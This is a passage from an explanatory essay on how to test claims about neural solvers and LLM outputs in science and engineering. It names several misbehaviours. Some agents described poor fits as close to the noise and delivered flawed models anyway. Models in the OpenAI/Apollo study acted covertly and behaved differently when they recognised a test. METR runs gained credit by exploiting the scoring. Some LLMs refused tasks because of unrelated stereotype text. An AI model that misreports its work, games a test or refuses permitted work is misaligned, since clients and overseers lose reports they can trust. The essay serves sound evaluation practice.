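A researcher can easily break the first rule by timing the conventional solver at a higher accuracy than the network reaches. Suppose the solver takes 100 seconds to reach an error of 0.01% and 1 second to reach 1%, while the network reaches 1% in half a second. The network is twice as fast at equal accuracy, but comparing it with the solver's 100-second run gives a speedup of 200.

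McGreivy and Hakim found 76 articles available by April 2023 that claimed to beat a conventional method. Of these, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule. They also repeated the comparisons in ten articles with stronger baselines, and the conventional method won in seven. One claimed 1,000-fold speedup fell to 7-fold, and another became a 10-fold slowdown. The ten were mostly highly cited articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so the seven-in-ten rate may not hold for the whole field.

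McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers rarely report failures. In a random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results, and 220 of them (94.8%) mentioned only positive ones. This could mean that the methods work, so they looked at physics-informed neural networks, which train on an equation's residual and are known to be slower than conventional solvers. Only 8% of 60 abstracts about these networks compared their efficiency with that of conventional methods, whereas 80% of the 76 articles that claimed to beat conventional methods did so in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim consider this evidence of biased reporting, but not proof.

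*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes a more direct test from psychology. In ordinary papers, 96% of results were positive, compared with 44% in registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results.

### What researchers have found since

The survey describes papers that are now more than three years old. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, studied a cost that speed comparisons often leave out, that of producing the training data and training the network. A network starts to save time only after this many runs:

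(cost of training data + cost of training) / (cost of a conventional solve − cost of a network run)

The paper that introduced the Fourier neural operator, a widely used network for such problems, reported 0.005 seconds per run against 2.2 for a conventional solver, a speedup of 440. But generating data and training took about 12 hours, so the network saves time overall only after roughly 20,000 runs. The paper's application needed 30,000 runs, which took the network about 12 hours in total and would have taken the solver just over 18, an overall speedup of about 1.5.

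Huang and colleagues also ran their own timing test of this type of network, on flow through porous rock. To keep its error below 1% and still save time overall, the network had to be used for at least 31,000 runs. The study covers only one equation, and they didn't tune the network, but most of their other choices favoured it.

Published accuracy wasn't always reproducible either. When Huang and colleagues reran another type of network with its original code, its mean squared errors on every non-trivial problem were 1.8 to 40 times larger than reported. But their own version of the Fourier neural operator did better than the original paper had reported.

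Sometimes the strongest alternative is a conventional method that also learns. In *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers*, Chatain, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2025) fitted the unknown coefficients of a finite-difference solver to data. Its errors were 10 to 100 times smaller than those of several neural networks, including on data unlike the training data. But all the test equations belonged to the family the solver was built to represent, and some of the data came from the same solver on a finer grid. The result supports using such a solver when the general form of the equation is known, but provides little evidence about other cases.

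A baseline can also be too general. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) warns against comparing a network trained for one equation and one geometry with a software library designed to handle many of each.

LLMs may make it cheaper to build a good baseline. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from deep-learning studies in leading journals and had Claude Opus 5 write a baseline for each. They scored it as

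(baseline − trivial) / (published − trivial)

where "trivial" is the score from, for example, always predicting the average. If the trivial score is 50%, the published model gets 90% and the baseline 88%, the result is 0.95. The median over the 36 tasks was 0.955, and in 12 of them the baseline matched or beat the published model.

These baselines were not always simple, since 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used a neural-network library. For most tasks the LLM could also read the published score, and the sample includes only studies with public data. Still, someone who receives a complicated model from an LLM can also ask for a simple one and compare the two on the same measurements.

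### Five devices and sixteen LLMs

Huang and colleagues tested a network that was supposed to learn how a source at one point affects every other point. On the rod with ice at both ends, heating point A warms point B exactly as much as heating B warms A. In a similar test problem, the network's predictions were almost perfect, but the relationship it had learned lacked this symmetry and differed from the true one by 30% to 47%.

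Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, treated LLM agents like an engineering office that supplies a model to a client. An agent received recorded measurements and a description of a device, and had to return a simulation model with a report. It built the model in Modelica, a language in which users connect library components such as springs, resistors and gears.

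| Device | What the agent had to work out |
|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | That something damps the motion |
| Sled on a spring | That friction acts on the sled |
| Electric motor with a flywheel | An inductance that barely affects the measurements |
| Battery-driven drive train | Why the speed falls during long runs |
| Switching magnet | The magnetic circuit of a real device |

The measurements for the first four devices came from hidden simulations with artificial noise, and those for the magnet came from a laboratory. Sixteen LLMs usually made three to five attempts per device. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on all four simulated devices every time, while seven LLMs never matched the measurements for any of them.

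For the simulated devices, Frochte and Schmidt divided the typical size of the residual by the noise. A perfect model gives a ratio of about 1, and they accepted ratios up to √2. At that limit, the model's own error is as large as the noise. For example, noise of 0.5 amperes and a model error of 0.5 amperes give a residual of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71 amperes, which is √2 times the noise.

### A drive train that creates energy

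In the drive train, a battery powers a motor that turns a load through a gear, and sensors record the battery current and the output speed. One delivered model had a residual of 1.03 times the noise on every experiment, including the one kept out of the fit. It also passed five experiments that no agent had seen. But over the 20 seconds of the first experiment, the model's motor takes in 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivers 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

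The error is in the link between electricity and motion. A motor of this kind generates a voltage proportional to its speed and a torque proportional to its current:

voltage = k × speed

torque = k × current

The constant k is the same in both equations because the electrical power going in (voltage × current) has to equal the mechanical power coming out (torque × speed). The Modelica library has a component with both equations and a single k. The agent instead built the link from a voltage source, a torque source and two multipliers, and fitted the multipliers separately, getting 0.614 for the voltage and 1.158 for the torque.

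The measurements couldn't reveal this because the other electrical values made up for it. An example with round numbers and a factor of two shows how, for a motor turning steadily at 100 radians per second:

| | Correct model | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Battery voltage | 105 V | 52.5 V |
| Resistance | 0.1 Ω | 0.05 Ω |
| Voltage constant | 1 | 0.5 |
| Torque constant | 1 | 1 |
| Voltage from the motor's rotation | 100 V | 50 V |
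| Current | 5 V / 0.1 Ω = 50 A | 2.5 V / 0.05 Ω = 50 A |
| Torque | 50 N m | 50 N m |
| Electrical power into the link | 5,000 W | 2,500 W |
| Mechanical power out | 5,000 W | 5,000 W |

Both models give the same current and torque, and therefore the same speed. This also holds when the current is changing. The equation for the current i is

L × (rate of change of i) = U − R i − k × speed

with inductance L, battery voltage U and resistance R. Halving L, U, R and this k halves both sides, so the equation has the same solution as before. A thousand more experiments that recorded only current and speed would fit both models equally well. In the delivered model, all four values were about 1.87 times too low.

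A power balance reveals the error without further measurements. The ratio of mechanical to electrical power in the link is

(1.158 × current × speed) / (0.614 × speed × current) = 1.158 / 0.614, or about 1.89

and it should be 1. A data sheet with the battery voltage would also have exposed the fault, as would a voltmeter reading.

Of 68 models with such a link, only this one failed the balance. The agent used Qwen3.8 with 27.8 billion parameters, the smallest LLM that had matched any device's measurements. In another run, the same LLM built the link the same way but used one constant for both multipliers, and that model was correct. Frochte and Schmidt have therefore shown that a physically impossible model can pass ordinary validation, but not that this happens often.

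### Different models that fit the same data

The drive-train models that matched the measurements contained at least 13 different combinations of components. Most of the differences, such as whether the motor and the load are modeled as one rotating mass or two, don't matter physically. Frochte and Schmidt point out that the count depends partly on how many ways the library offers to build the same thing.

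Some models slow the drive with a torque proportional to speed, while others use a constant friction torque of about 17 newton metres. After the start, the output speed stays within 15% of its average in every experiment, so the proportional torque is also almost constant, at 14 to 17 newton metres. The difference between the two torques is small compared with the brake torque of 50 to 600 newton metres.

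When both mechanisms are fitted as closely as possible, the wrong one's typical residual is only about 1% larger. Over 14,000 data points, that difference is enough to favor the right mechanism statistically, but both residuals are far below the threshold. An experiment could distinguish the mechanisms by slowing the drive almost to a standstill, where a torque proportional to speed nearly vanishes but a constant torque doesn't. This would take about four times the current used in the existing experiments.

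Models that fit the same measurements can differ greatly outside the measured range. Nineteen sled models passed on the original measurements. When Frochte and Schmidt tripled the forces, the largest residual was still 1.01 times the noise for the best model, but 1,035 times the noise for the worst. The original experiments had used too few levels of force to determine how the friction works.

### Failures that the agents could have seen

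On the simulated devices, 48 models built from permitted components didn't match the measurements closely enough. In two cases, the agent had left its initial guesses in the file instead of the fitted values. Forty of the other 46 already exceeded the error threshold on the data the agent had used for fitting, and the remaining six failed only on the validation experiment.

The agents knew the noise level and had calculated the errors, so they only had to divide the error by the noise to check the fit. In 23 of the 40 cases, the agent reported a residual above the noise or a limitation of the model but still delivered the model. In 11 others, the agent described a poor fit as close to the noise. In one of these, the error was 0.858 amperes and the noise was 0.5 amperes, a ratio of 1.72.

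Many of these fits failed because the agents reconstructed the applied force incorrectly. The files listed the force every 0.05 seconds, and the agents joined the points with straight lines, which turned each sudden step into a ramp. The fitted parameter values were then wrong because they compensated for this error. For the sled, eight runs with LLMs from four companies put the mass about 2.5% off, and two of them agreed to four significant figures, so agreement between LLMs didn't mean that the answer was right here either.

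The agents had known the noise level but not the threshold. In a follow-up, Frochte and Schmidt repeated tasks on which two LLMs had often failed. None of nine runs succeeded with the original instructions, but 13 of 24 did when the instructions stated the threshold. In 13 of those 24 runs, the instructions also told the agent to compare every error with the threshold, repair the model if necessary and report any remaining shortfall. Eight of these 13 runs succeeded, compared with 5 of the 11 that were given only the threshold, but these numbers are too small to show that the extra instructions helped.

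Stating the threshold didn't tell the agents what was wrong. In every successful run, the agent had stopped joining the points with straight lines. Six runs with Claude Sonnet 5 on the sled still exceeded the threshold on their fitting data, but the agents disclosed this in all six reports, which at least warned the client.

### What each check catches

Frochte and Schmidt accept a model in layers, because a model can pass one check and fail another:

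| Check | What the client does | A fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted components | Compiles the file and reads how the model represents the physics | A fitted formula that matches the spring's motion but contains no spring |
| Parameters | Compares fitted values with independent ones | A mass 1.05% too low where the limit is 1% |
| Behaviour | Reruns the file and compares the residual with the threshold | A fit at 3.6 times the noise |
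| Physical law | Checks that power in equals power out | The drive train that creates energy |
| File against report | Compares the values in both | A report of an excellent fit, with initial guesses in the file |
| Expert reading | Asks whether each part corresponds to a part of the device | A magnet model that counts the same air gap twice |

Frochte and Schmidt made the fitted formula in the first row for comparison. It passed every behaviour test on the original spring, including the unseen experiments. When they increased the mass or the spring's stiffness by 50%, the formula's error rose to between 274 and 387 times the noise. They could change the same parameter in the models built from components, and the errors stayed below 1.2 times the noise. A client who plans a new version of the device therefore needs the components, though one who will never change it may not.

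For the magnet, comparing residuals with a threshold didn't work well. Even a useful model has a large residual if it is slightly wrong about when the magnet snaps shut, so only one of 35 models passed. Frochte and Schmidt instead checked nine features, such as whether the closing time was correct to within 20%, and 14 models passed. That test was too lenient because it accepted five of the seven models that the magnet's builder rated "not good".

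The builder also read seven of the models without knowing which LLM had produced them. He judged that two of them, from Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, behaved equally well. For a magnet of a different shape, he would adapt the Opus model, because its dimensions were close to those of the real parts, but he would refit the Kimi model, because its lengths and areas corresponded to nothing in the device. When the agents later received a drawing of the magnet, four of five Opus models had the pole radii right to within 1%.

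## Whether success on known questions carries over to unknown ones

The magnet's builder had a reason to expect the Opus model to work for a magnet of a different shape, because its dimensions were close to those of the real parts. Someone who gets an LLM's answer to a question nobody else has answered usually has no such reason, only the LLM's record on other questions. The argument from that record goes like this:

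1. The LLM got 95% of the known questions right.
2. The unknown questions are like the known ones in every respect that affects whether the LLM succeeds.
3. The LLM will therefore get about 95% of the unknown questions right.

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error in the first step. If a tester draws the known questions at random from all the questions she cares about, the second step needs little further argument. The refrigerant company can do this for every paper its chemists can read, but not for scans with illegible exponents, just as the glaciologist can't sample the year 2050. In such cases somebody has to argue for the second step. Philosophers and sociologists of science have disagreed since the 1980s about how much such arguments can establish, mostly in disputes about laboratory instruments.

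### Instruments that reproduce known results

Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes about the philosophy of experiment, thinks physicists have reason to trust an instrument partly when it reproduces what they already know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin later revised with Slobodan Perović, gives the example of a new type of spectrometer, which measures the wavelengths in light. Hydrogen emits a well-known set of wavelengths called the Balmer series. If the spectrometer measures that series correctly, physicists have more reason to believe its results for an unknown substance, and if it doesn't, they have good reason to doubt its other results.

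A known signal can sometimes be measured along with the unknown one. In the 1940s, experimenters measuring the infrared spectra of organic molecules couldn't always prepare a pure sample, so they sometimes put the substance in an oil paste. The oil's known spectrum then had to appear on top of the substance's, which let them check every measurement. The refrigerant company could similarly mix a few papers its chemists have already read into each batch of unread ones.

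A harder case is Giacomo Morpurgo's search for free quarks, which would carry one or two thirds of an electron's charge. His apparatus at first gave a continuous spread of charges, although decades of experiments had found only whole multiples of the electron's charge. He moved two plates further apart, got whole multiples, and reported no sign of fractional charges. The sociologist Andrew Pickering describes this as adjusting the apparatus and the theory until they agreed. Franklin replies that the apparatus had failed a check against known results, and that Morpurgo could trust it to look for fractional charges only once it passed.

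Pickering's worry partly remains, though, because nobody could supply a known one-third charge to test whether the adjusted apparatus would still register it. A user who rewords a prompt until the known answers come out right has a similar problem if the unknown answers are of a different kind.

### Collins's objection and the gravity-wave dispute

The sociologist Harry Collins calls the underlying problem the experimenters' regress. A correct result is one that comes from a good apparatus, but a good apparatus is one that gives correct results. Some instruments avoid this circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* quotes Collins on a type of laser that was hard to build but could vaporise concrete, so it was obvious whether a given one worked. Among LLM outputs, a formal proof that a checker accepts is a similar case, but a rate constant from an illegible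 scan has no such clear test.

Collins's main example is Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. Six other experiments found none. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and could detect them, but neither Weber nor the critics could detect such pulses with Weber's analysis procedure. Collins argues that one could still dispute whether an artificial pulse mimics a gravitational wave, and that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by refusing to accept the pulses as a test.

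Franklin replies that the critics had good reasons for rejecting Weber's result and didn't rely on the pulses alone. When Weber suggested that real gravitational pulses were longer than expected and that his procedure was better at finding them, the critics searched for long pulses and ran his procedure on their own data. They still found nothing. They also exchanged data and programs. Weber had admitted a programming error that created false coincidences between his two detectors, and had reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart. Franklin adds that the case is unusual because in most physics experiments the known signal is clearly an adequate stand-in for the unknown one.

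Collins and Franklin are closer than their dispute suggests. Collins denies that he thinks the critics behaved irrationally. He thinks no formal criterion could have forced the conclusion, so the scientific community had to negotiate it, and careers and interests played a part. Franklin agrees that nobody applied a formal rule, but calls the outcome a reasoned judgement. On the evidence about Weber's analysis, Franklin has the better case. Collins is still right that success on known signals doesn't show that the unknown signal is similar. The critics dealt with this by testing whether one specific difference, the length of the pulses, mattered. An LLM's user can likewise test whether a specific difference between known and unknown questions matters, but only if somebody has thought of that difference.

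Testing against known answers also raises the question of how those answers are known. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, separates this question from Collins's circle. An independently measured signal breaks the circle, but the instrument that measured it also had to be checked, as did the instrument used to check it. Scientists stop this chain of checks by making provisional assumptions, which they correct later. They trusted the first temperature instruments partly because the readings mostly agreed with people's sense of hot and cold, then used those instruments to show where that sense misleads.

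Answer keys develop in a similar way. The chemists start with their own readings, go back to the page where the LLM's readings differ, and occasionally correct the key. This works because they can check the page. Boyd warns that predictions can agree with each other regardless of the facts, so agreement among LLMs can't replace checking the page.

### Models of open systems

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. They use "verify" to mean proving something true, whereas engineers use it to mean checking that equations are solved correctly. They accept that people can prove things about closed mathematical systems, such as algorithms, but a natural system is open, meaning that things the model leaves out can change the result.

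They illustrate this with someone who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the speaker goes out because of a death in the family. The statement was honest about the speaker's plan but incomplete. Groundwater models are also incomplete, because hydrologists typically measure the properties of rock on a small scale and at a limited number of places, while the model needs values for blocks that are metres or kilometres wide.

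Success is inconclusive too. If you find the speaker at home revising the paper, you can't conclude that it is raining, because the paper may have been urgent. Likewise, a model that matches the data may be wrong, as the drive train model that created energy was, because other models can match the same data. Oreskes and colleagues therefore prefer the term "confirmation", which is a matter of degree. Each match makes the model more likely to be sound, especially if the tests are numerous and varied, but no number of matches proves that it is. They add that the same is no doubt true of many economic and artificial intelligence models.

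They also cite a direct test of whether success carries over, in which hydrologists went back to groundwater models years later and compared the predictions with what had happened. In a review of five such studies, none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Typically the modellers had misunderstood the system or hadn't foreseen a later change in it, and several had calibrated on records too short to include the full range of conditions. Five models from before 1994 can't establish how often models fail in general, but they show that a model that fits past data well can still predict poorly.

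Modellers have never agreed on how to respond to Oreskes and colleagues. Rykiel (1996) found writers who considered validation essential, others who considered it impossible, and others who thought modellers could only invalidate a model. The usual reply is that validating a model means showing that it is adequate for a purpose, not that it is true. Jakeman and colleagues similarly treat trustworthiness as a spectrum, which is close to the idea that a model can be confirmed by degrees.

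The reply works well when the purpose leaves a wide margin for error. Even without sliding, the ice would have to thin from 200 metres to about 138 before its speed fell to the road builder's limit of ten metres a year. The model can be wrong in many ways without affecting the road builder's decision.

Oreskes and colleagues object that somebody still has to decide what is adequate. They quote a hydrologist who suggests relaxing the criterion to something more plausible when the data are too uncertain to meet it. Deriving the threshold from the decision beforehand, as the refrigerant company did, prevents this relaxation. But "adequate in 2050" is still a prediction about untested conditions. A modest purpose reduces how much past success has to carry over to those conditions, though it doesn't eliminate the need.

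Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, also think that engineers can verify programs with a high degree of confidence but that validation is the main bottleneck for reliable predictions. McNamara, Trucano and Backus, in *Verification and validation as applied epistemology*, sum up the US weapons laboratories' long effort to assess their models with "There is no answer. There's a process--and a lot of politics."

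### Why LLMs make the inference harder

In the glacier formula, speed rises smoothly with thickness, so a program that correctly gives 36 metres a year for ice 190 metres thick and 44 for 200 metres should give about 40 for 195 metres, even if that thickness was not tested. A bug that affected only 195 metres would need its own instruction in the code, where a reader could find it.

No known formula connects one question put to an LLM with the next. Suppose a column in one table of rate constants is headed "k (10⁻¹⁵)" and a column in another is headed "10¹⁵ k". In both, an entry of 4.5 means 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. An LLM could read a hundred tables of the first kind correctly and still return 4.5 × 10¹⁵ for the second. That value is absurd enough to catch, but a mistake about whether a rate applies at room temperature wouldn't be.

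*Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines for social scientists, describes further differences of this kind. Two prompts that seem to mean the same thing can produce quite different performance. An LLM may also refuse a task because the text contains a racial stereotype, even one unrelated to the task. A researcher using an LLM to label newspaper articles could therefore get good labels for most of them and refusals for a few that are no harder to label.

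Argyle and colleagues also point out that one success shows an LLM can do a task at least sometimes, but one failure doesn't show that it can't, because the prompt or the choice of model may be at fault. They want researchers to state the conditions under which a result should hold, not just say that an LLM "can" do something. Closely related skills may need separate tests too. For example, an LLM that lists only real papers for a literature review may still omit half the field or summarise the papers wrongly.

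Exams for people rely on related skills going together. A student who can define a rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise one, so the examiner needn't test both. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this assumption on LLMs in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), using concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time but often failed to use them. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. Newer models may do better on these concepts, but the assumption that related skills go together still needs testing for each kind of task.

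Results on easier questions can also be a poor guide to harder ones. In spring 2025, leading models did well in mathematics contests that require only a final number. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade full proofs by the same kind of model on problems from that year's US Mathematical Olympiad. The best model scored about 25% and the others less than 5%, so the high scores on final answers had overstated how well the models could write proofs. Those proof scores were out of date by July, when unreleased systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires proofs.

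The LLMs' finite element programs were just as uneven: nearly every model solved the meshing task, and almost none solved the one on plate elements. A model that does better on one broad benchmark usually does better on others, so scores help with choosing between models, but the engineer can't work out from those scores how often the chosen model will be right about plate elements.

People tend to overestimate how well an LLM's success on one question predicts its success on another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people use an LLM's answer to one question to judge its ability on another. They found that where mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it, because its good answers lead them to trust it with questions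 it gets wrong.

### A test with the wrong mix of questions

Even if an LLM's skill on each type of question never changes, its overall score depends on the mix. Suppose it reads 90% of recent papers correctly and 60% of old scans. A test with 80 recent papers and 20 scans gives

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

but an archive in which 70% of the papers are old scans gives

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%

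The tester can calculate the 69% in advance if she has recorded the types separately and knows the mix in the archive. This estimate is less certain than the original score because most of it rests on only 20 scans. Its margin of error is about 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the original. Testing more scans would improve the estimate more than testing more papers of both types.

Reweighting can't help with a type that the test left out. If a tenth of the archive is handwritten notebooks, and the rest has the mix above, the overall success rate could be from 62%, if the LLM fails on every notebook, to 72%, if it succeeds on all of them. If notebooks were half of the archive, the range would widen to about 35% to 85%.

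The mix also changes for reasons unrelated to the LLM. Once the chemists trust the LLM with recent papers, they may start sending it the ones they find difficult themselves. Its success rate will then fall even though the LLM hasn't changed.

### LLMs that recognise tests

Even if the test questions perfectly match those asked in real use, the score can be misleading if the LLM behaves differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published measurements of what they called covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Training designed to prevent these actions reduced their rate in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert actions became less frequent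 when the researchers increased this awareness and more frequent when they reduced it. They therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

These measurements concern rule-breaking by an older model, not the accuracy of extracted numbers, but the same mechanism could affect an accuracy score. Suppose an LLM gets 95% of questions right when it classifies them as part of a test and 85% otherwise. If it classifies 80% of test questions this way but only 10% of everyday ones, it will score 93% on the test and 86% in use. Adding more test questions of the same kind would only make the estimate of the 93% more precise. Mixing known questions into ordinary work, in the same format and at the same times of day, should bring the two figures closer together.

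### Agents that exploit the scoring

An agent can also raise its score without acquiring the skill. In the simplest case, its glacier program prints 44 whenever the thickness is 200 metres. The program passes the known-answer test but is useless for any other glacier. The glaciologist can catch this by choosing new inputs after the agent submits the program.

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to cheat. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. METR doesn't regard these figures as robust.

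The counting can matter a lot. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 30 hours. It solves 8 properly, gets credit for 6 by exploiting the scoring, and fails the other 6.

| How the tester counts the 6 exploited runs | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 8 of 20, or 40% | Below 30 hours |
| As successes | 14 of 20, or 70% | Above 30 hours |
| Leaves them out | 8 of 14, or 57% | Above 30 hours |

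Someone who needs the work done should count the exploited runs as failures, because a gamed score doesn't mean the work was done. The choice is harder for someone measuring what the model is capable of, since it might have solved some of those tasks properly without the shortcut. Leaving the runs out assumes the model would have solved those tasks as often as the others. The best option is to repair the scoring and repeat the tasks. Testers must first find the exploited runs, so they have to read logs and outputs from successful runs as well as failed ones.

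### Matching the difficulty

The tester can strengthen the inference by making the known and unknown questions more alike. She can't judge an unknown question's difficulty by whether the LLM gets it right, so she needs features she can see beforehand, such as the age of a paper, the sharpness of the scan, the number of tables or the time an expert would need. She then compares each unknown question with known ones that have similar features.

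Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They rated questions on 18 scales, such as how much knowledge or reasoning each one demands, and used the ratings to predict whether 15 LLMs would answer correctly. They predicted this better than methods that learned directly from the questions' text, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. A tester with a few hundred questions could do something simpler, like grouping them by two or three features.

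Easy questions should be checked too. Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that LLMs did better on questions people found easy, but made errors at every level of difficulty.

Testers who match questions by visible features may also test only what they expect to matter. Oreskes and colleagues disagree with modellers who consider tests outside the conditions of interest a waste of resources, because varied tests can reveal faults that similar tests share. The chemists could add a few papers on reactions in water, even though the company doesn't plan to use those reactions. If the LLM returns the rates from those papers in the wrong units, it may also be filling in the usual units for the refrigerant papers instead of extracting the stated ones.

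### A graded series of questions

When the questions of interest have no answers, a tester can build a series of known ones that gradually approaches them. The chemists can take 100 clear papers and blur the pages in steps, so that they know the answers however bad the copy becomes. The results might look like this:

| Blur | Right | Wrong | No value returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 1 | 1 |
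| Slight | 97 | 1 | 2 |
| Moderate | 92 | 2 | 6 |
| Strong | 70 | 9 | 21 |
| Severe | 25 | 31 | 44 |

If the chemists had stopped at moderate blur, they would probably have expected three or four wrong values at the next step, not nine. The series needs to continue until its questions are at least as difficult as the real ones. If the company's illegible scans look about as bad as the pages with strong or severe blur, the company shouldn't accept the LLM's values for them.

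Collins's objection also applies to this test, because artificial blur may differ from faded ink or a crease through the exponent. The chemists can check by finding papers for which the company has a bad scan and a library has a clean copy. If the LLM does about as well on 30 of those scans as on pages with similar artificial blur, the series is a reasonable stand-in for real bad scans. If it does much worse, the real scans differ from the artificial ones in a way that affects the LLM's accuracy.

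A glaciologist can test how her model's error changes as it predicts further ahead. She calibrates the model on data up to 1990 and predicts 2000, 2010 and 2020. If the errors are 3%, 6% and 11%, she shouldn't expect an error as low as 5% for 2050. This test works for an equation-based model, but an LLM that predicts glacier speeds directly may have been trained on the 2010 measurements, so it can be tested this way only on dates after its training data end.

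### Checking answers that become known later

Some unknown answers later become known. A library may find a clean copy, a laboratory may repeat the measurement, or a forecast year such as 2030 may arrive. If the company has stored the LLM's values with their dates, it can then compare them with the answers, as the hydrologists did with their groundwater models. This comparison is the most direct evidence of whether success carried over, because it uses the actual questions rather than stand-ins.

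However, the answers that become known are seldom a random sample. Suppose the company uses the LLM's values to keep 300 compounds and drop 700. Its laboratory will measure the 300 and find the ones it wrongly kept. Nobody will measure the 700, so any valuable compound among them will stay undiscovered. The company can measure a random 30 of the dropped compounds, but even if all 30 were rightly dropped, the error rate could still be as high as about 10% by the rule of three, or 70 compounds. Whether to measure more depends on how much a lost compound would be worth.

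Later checks also take time, and the provider may replace the LLM before the results come in. The results would still apply to the values the company has already used, but they would provide much less evidence about the new LLM.

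## Checking one answer that has no key

An engineer who has to decide this week can't wait for a measurement to show whether an LLM's answer was right. If the LLM gets 80% of comparable questions right, she still doesn't know whether this answer is one of the 20% it gets wrong. She can still check the answer in several ways without a reference answer.

### Six checks on one formula

Suppose she asks an LLM for the temperature in the middle of a rod with ice at both ends. The rod has uniform heating q and loses heat through its sides, so in suitable units

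−u″ + m²u = q

where m measures how easily the heat escapes. For a rod of length L, the LLM answers

midpoint temperature = qL² / (8 + m²L²)

This is wrong, but it passes some of the checks.

She can start with the units. The term u″ has units of temperature over length squared, so q must have the same units, and m² must have units of one over length squared. That makes qL² a temperature and m²L² a plain number, as they should be. This check would catch a missing L but not a wrong number, such as a 2 in place of the 8.

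Next she tries limiting cases with known results. Without heat loss, the textbook answer is qL²/8, and the formula gives that for m = 0. With very strong heat loss, hardly any heat reaches the ends, so the temperature in the middle should approach q/m², and it does. These checks miss errors that vanish at both extremes.

To substitute the answer into the equation, she needs the temperature along the whole rod. The LLM replies that it assumed a parabola, which for L = 1, q = 1 and m = 4 is u = x(1 − x)/6. The left side of the equation should equal 1 everywhere. It does in the middle, where it is 1/3 + 2/3, but it falls to 1/3 at the ends, so the formula is wrong. She also has to check the end temperatures, because a constant temperature of 1/16 satisfies the equation everywhere, even though the ice keeps the ends at 0. Substitution also can't show that she started from the right equation.

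Another check is whether conserved quantities balance. The heating supplies 1 unit of heat, but with the parabola only 0.44 leaves through the sides and 0.33 through the ends, so 22% is missing. This check is most useful when the LLM gives only totals, or when the measurements can't reveal the fault, as with the drive train that created energy. It misses errors in where the heat leaves. For example, the constant temperature balances exactly, even though it wrongly sends all the heat out through the sides.

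She can also recompute the answer by an unrelated method. A grid program with h = 1/10, which assumes nothing about the shape of the curve, gives 0.0457 in the middle, while the LLM's formula gives 0.0417. The exact value is 0.0459. But both methods use the same equation and the same m, so recomputing would not reveal a mistake in the equation or in m.

Finally, the LLM can write a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The correct formula for the whole rod is

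u = (q/m²) × [1 − cosh(m(x − L/2)) / cosh(mL/2)]

and a proof that it satisfies the equation and is zero at both ends covers every rod with positive m, not just one. It misses errors in the statement. If the statement leaves out the ends, Lean will also accept a proof that the constant temperature q/m² is a solution.

### Combining the record with a check

If r is the LLM's success rate on comparable questions, a the share of right answers that pass a check, and b the share of wrong answers that pass it, then

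probability that a passing answer is right = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

Suppose the LLM is right 80% of the time, and the check passes every right answer and 20% of the wrong ones. An answer that passes is right with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.04), or 95%. If the LLM is right only 40% of the time on questions like the engineer's, that probability falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.12), or 77%. So she still has to ask whether her question is harder than the ones with known answers.

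She can make up for a poor record by adding a second check that catches different errors. If the second check also passes 20% of the wrong answers that passed the first, the 77% rises to 94%. But the parabola formula passed the units check and both limiting cases despite being wrong, so passing all three was no evidence against its error.

She also has to estimate the 20%, which she can do by collecting wrong answers to similar questions and counting how many pass. If 4 out of 20 do, the 95% interval for b runs from 8% to 42%, so the 77% could be anything from 62% to 89%.

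### When a small residual hides a large error

Computers can carry out the substitution check automatically, which makes it popular for equations without known solutions. Du, Sun and Yang (2026), in *AutoNumerics*, had agents based on GPT-4.1 write solvers for 24 problems. They could measure the error directly for the 19 with an exact solution, and one more had a solution in implicit form. For the other four they relied on the relative residual:

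‖L(u) − f‖ / (‖f‖ + 10⁻¹²)

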